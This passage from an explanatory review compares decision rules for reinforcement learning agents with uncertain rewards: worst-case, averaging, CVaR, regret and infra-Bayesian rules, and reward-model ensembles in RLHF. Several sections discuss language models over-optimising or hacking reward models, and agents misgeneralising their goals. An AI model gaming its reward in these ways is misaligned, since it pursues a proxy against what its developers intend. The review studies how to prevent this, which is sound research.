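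The robot did not know whether lava was good or bad, but the experimenters counted every step into lava as a failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the same robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They did not test averaging over the possible rewards because, they argued, it ignores the uncertainty they had worked to measure. If an averaging robot thought lava was equally likely to be good or bad, it would give lava an average value of zero and treat it as neutral ground.

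A preliminary trial showed that two details of the worst-case rule matter. The first was the zero point of the rewards, which had to be the same for every candidate reward function to make them comparable. Setting it at the average behaviour on the training map worked best. The second was whether the robot took the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Taking it at each step was much more reliable, probably because the robot had only a small sample of reward functions. The whole-path version needed a single sampled function to penalise every dangerous terrain at once. The step-by-step version uses a rectangular set, which exaggerates doubt about a single shared sign, but here it made up for gaps in the sample.

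Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, suspected that the step-by-step version was too pessimistic. In their version, an opponent picks one reward function for the whole task from those that make an expert's demonstration close to optimal. In one test, the expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that included a fifth. Over 100 runs, the worst-case agent never entered the fifth terrain. When one move in ten went in a random direction, it occasionally strayed in.

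The comparison agent knew the values of the first four terrains and drew a random value between −1 and 0 for the fifth, which it sometimes crossed. It acted on the random draw rather than the average of the possible values, and the range included no positive values. The average is −0.5, equal to the value of the worst known terrain, so an agent that used the average would also have had reason to avoid the fifth terrain.

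In a second test, a worst-case agent controlled a cart balancing a pole and earned 1 point for each step it kept the pole up. Each step in a blue zone subtracted 2 points and each step in a yellow zone added 2, but the agent did not know either value or its sign. After seeing a demonstration by an expert trained with only the blue zone, it avoided both zones. It entered the yellow zone only after a second demonstration, by an expert trained with only that zone. The agent therefore missed a gain until a demonstration revealed the sign, much as the reservoir agent does until it can ask the owner. Huang and colleagues did not report how much reward the agent lost this way, or run an averaging agent for comparison.

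*Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019) came closest to a direct test. A moving point had to cross a square containing nine zones to reach the opposite corner. Each of 18 candidate reward functions made one zone worth either +10 or −10. If all 18 are equally likely, the bonuses and penalties cancel, so an agent that maximizes expected reward would ignore the zones and head for the goal, while a worst-case agent has reason to go round them.

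Eysenbach and colleagues' worst-case method trained the policy against the average of the opponent's past choices and reached the highest possible worst-case score. A simpler method, which retrained the policy against whichever reward function was currently worst, cycled without converging. Neither method solved a harder version with a car. Some of their experiments left the sign of the bonus unknown, but they tested the expected-value rule only on the nine reward functions with negative bonuses, so they did not run both rules on the same unknown-sign problem.

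### Trading the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose a point between the two rules. Their agent has a probability distribution over reward functions and maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[J],$$

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the agent maximises the average, and at 0 it considers only the worst fraction of cases.

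One test involved a factory machine that ages through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very costly, especially for an old machine. An agent that maximized its average reward over 2,000 sampled reward functions never replaced anything. An agent that considered only the worst 1% sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Agents with settings between these two did slightly worse on average than the first agent but much better in the worst cases. The agents were uncertain only about the size of the costs, so the test did not cover uncertainty about the sign of the objective.

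In another test, the agent saw a demonstration that crossed only white squares of a grid. It then had to reach an exit, and the shortest route crossed red squares. The averaging agent took this shortcut. At λ = 0, an agent that considered only its own score cut through one red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and a detour would cross more of them. An agent that considered the difference between its score and the demonstrator's avoided red completely. The demonstrator had never entered a red square, so under any reward function that penalized red heavily, the shortcut scored far below the demonstration.

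Changing the zero point therefore changed the agent's behaviour, even though its evidence and degree of caution stayed the same. The demonstration had suggested that white was better than red, so the agent was mostly uncertain about how much better. Both versions outperformed an earlier worst-case method and an earlier risk-neutral one. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods under the agent's own probability distribution, so the test could not measure what happens if that distribution is wrong. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions.

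### How far to trust a proxy

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how long an agent can safely keep improving a proxy. Their answer comes from geometry. A policy's score is the sum of its counts μ multiplied by the rewards, so counts and rewards can each be drawn as an arrow. A change of policy is an arrow too, and it raises the score under a reward function exactly when the angle between the two arrows is below 90°. (Karwowski and colleagues first remove any part of the reward that no change of policy can affect.)

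Suppose the true reward lies within an angle t of the proxy, and the agent is considering a change at an angle s to the proxy. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy from the change, so the angle between them is s + t. The change is guaranteed to help only if

$$s + t < 90^\circ, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \cos s > \sin t.$$

Here cos s is the rate at which the change raises the proxy, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate.

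| Largest possible angle t | Fraction of the fastest rate that the change must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10° | 17% |
| 30° | 50% |
| 60° | 87% |
| 90° | 100% |

No change can exceed 100%, so no change is safe at t = 90°. The reward −R is 180° from R, so an agent that cannot rule out a reversed sign should not start optimising.

For smaller angles, the same inequality gives a stopping rule. An agent can usually move straight along the proxy at first, until it reaches a limit, such as an action it has already stopped taking and so can't take less often. It then has to turn aside, which increases s, and each further limit turns it more. The agent should stop when its rate of improvement falls below sin t times the fastest rate. If the rate only falls, the policy at that point has the best worst case along the path.

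An agent that can choose any policy, not just one on this path, does best in the worst case by maximising its proxy score minus a penalty for whatever it does at right angles to the proxy. This objective has the same form as J_A − |J_B|, with the proxy as A. The penalty is proportional to tan t, so it grows without limit as t approaches 90°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one, which gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true score rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It lost less when t was small. Stopping early could not have helped in the other experiments, since there was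 no fall to prevent.

Two random reward functions with many components are almost at right angles, so most of these proxies pointed at least slightly in the right direction. The experiment was not designed to test reversed proxies. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on t. If the limit is too low, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops.

### Asking for help

A cautious agent has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained many neural networks to predict rewards from the same data, each with a different random start. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar cases and tend to differ on new ones. The agent repeatedly draws N networks, picks the k that predict the lowest reward for its policy, and improves the policy's average reward under those k. Setting k = N averages over all the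 networks drawn, while "1-of-20" (k = 1, N = 20) is close to the worst-case rule.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues showed agents handwritten digits. An agent earned 1 for naming a digit correctly, 0 for a mistake and 0.25 for asking for help. The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothing and letters. An ordinary agent that relied on a single network asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing images. When the 1-of-20 agent planned for one image at a time, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. Many of the letters it did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits.

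Caution had little downside on familiar digits. All the agents were between 96.9% and 99.4% accurate, and even the 1-of-20 agent asked for help less than 2% of the time.

But when the 1-of-20 agent had to plan for all the clothing images together, it asked for help with only 29% of them. It had to find the networks that were worst on average over the whole set, which made it less cautious because a network that was pessimistic about one shoe might be optimistic about another. As in Lavaland, the agent was more cautious when it could take the worst case separately for each situation.

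No reward in this task was negative, but in a variant without a help button, the reward for each choice could be positive or negative. The reward for choosing digit a was a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if not, so the possible gain and loss were both larger for higher digits. An agent that thought all ten digits equally likely would expect a reward of −0.1 from any choice, so one that maximized expected reward would have no preference. When shown clothing instead of a digit, the more cautious agents chose lower digits on average.

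The agents also learned to drive in a grid world where, during training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, averaging agents almost always kept driving at full speed, while cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer of them. But the agents needed enough experience to know what was safe. When trained on 1% of the digit images with some noise in the rewards, agents with a stronger preference for the worst case did not ask for help more often, because they had not learned that asking reliably brought a reward.

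### When the prior is wrong

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares an infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian ones. In the main test, the agent chooses repeatedly between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent has none and plans for the worse of the two kinds of world.

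| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did no better than an expected-value agent with the right probability. It did far better than one whose probability was badly wrong, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian. A wrong probability did so much more harm than needless caution because the possible loss was 1,000, an imbalance that the reservoir does not have.

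Aryal and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which one arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payoff. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the two ranges would also have picked the second arm.

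In both tests, the agents knew that more reward was better and saw what they received, so neither test concerned an unknown objective. The results support the complaint that an expected-value agent's decisions are only as good as its probability estimates, but they do not show which rule suits an agent that cannot see its true reward.

### Regret and rare situations

An agent can also learn the wrong objective when its reward function is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. If a mouse in a simulated maze nearly always finds cheese in the top left corner, training may teach it to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why training for the highest average score permits this. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that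 always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which imperfect training may not correct. An opponent that selects mazes with high regret will keep choosing the ones where the cheese is elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random mazes with methods that favour high-regret mazes. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed unless about 10% of mazes had it elsewhere. The regret methods all succeeded when 1% of mazes did, and some succeeded with fewer. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1% of mazes to have the cheese off the dish.

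In a third task, with keys and chests, ordinary training beat one of the regret methods. That method calculated regret by using the best score it had seen so far as an estimate of the best possible score. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the rare mazes, so it underestimated the regret there and trained on the wrong mazes. When the researchers supplied the true best score, their most flexible method worked in all three tasks at every nonzero frequency they tried, down to 0.001%.

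They also show that a worst-case opponent, which looks for low scores instead of high regret, can fail to prevent the problem if the mouse scores low in some mazes whatever it does. For example, the mouse gets the lowest score in an unsolvable maze but learns nothing from it. These results favour regret over the plain worst case for training, but they assume that the reward for reaching the cheese is reliable and its sign is known.

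### Several reward models at once

Developers of language models face uncertain rewards whenever they train a reward model on human judgements. The language model may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, in which case more training makes the answers worse. A common remedy is to use an ensemble of reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

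Taking the minimum reward across several models avoids overrating an answer as long as at least one of the models does not overrate it, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same idea to training a language model directly on people's preferences. It uses the minimum of the rewards implied by several trained versions of the model.

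Results are mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining reward models substantially reduced reward hacking, particularly when some of the human labels were wrong. But *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which repeated the cycle of training reward models and language models several times, found that the ways of combining reward models performed similarly, and that the mean gave no significant gain over using only the latest reward model. Both the mean and the minimum did better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with models of 70 million. Caution did not noticeably harm performance in these tests, but running several reward models takes more time and memory.

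None of these combinations can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose an answer's true value is 2, and three models rate it 1, 2 and 3. The minimum is 1, which is below the true value. If all three also overrate the answer by 3, they give 4, 5 and 6. The minimum is now 4, twice the true value, but a penalty for disagreement stays the same because the models disagree as much as before. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* therefore concludes that estimating the risk of a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble. One source would be new human ratings of the answers that the language model now prefers.

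A reversed sign is an extreme shared error. If someone swaps the labels "better" and "worse" in the training data, every model learns −r instead of r, and the mean and the minimum both reward the worst answers. If the sign is flipped after the models produce their scores, as in the GPT-2 incident, taking the minimum is no longer cautious, because the language model would be trained to maximise the highest of the reversed scores.

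An ensemble can represent doubt about the sign only if it contains both signs. With one model for r and one for −r, the minimum of the two scores is −|r|, so a language model trained on it would move towards answers that both models score near zero. The mean would be zero for every answer, leaving only the KL penalty, so the language model would not change. With credence p in r, the average becomes (2p − 1)r. At p = 0.51 that is r with a fiftieth of its usual weight, and the KL penalty would keep the change small. The penalty removes the jump in behaviour at p = 0.5, as the penalty on extreme water levels does in the reservoir example. Developers already use the KL penalty for other reasons, so averaging would be less reckless here than the simple sign-flip case suggests, though someone would still have to notice that the sign was in doubt.
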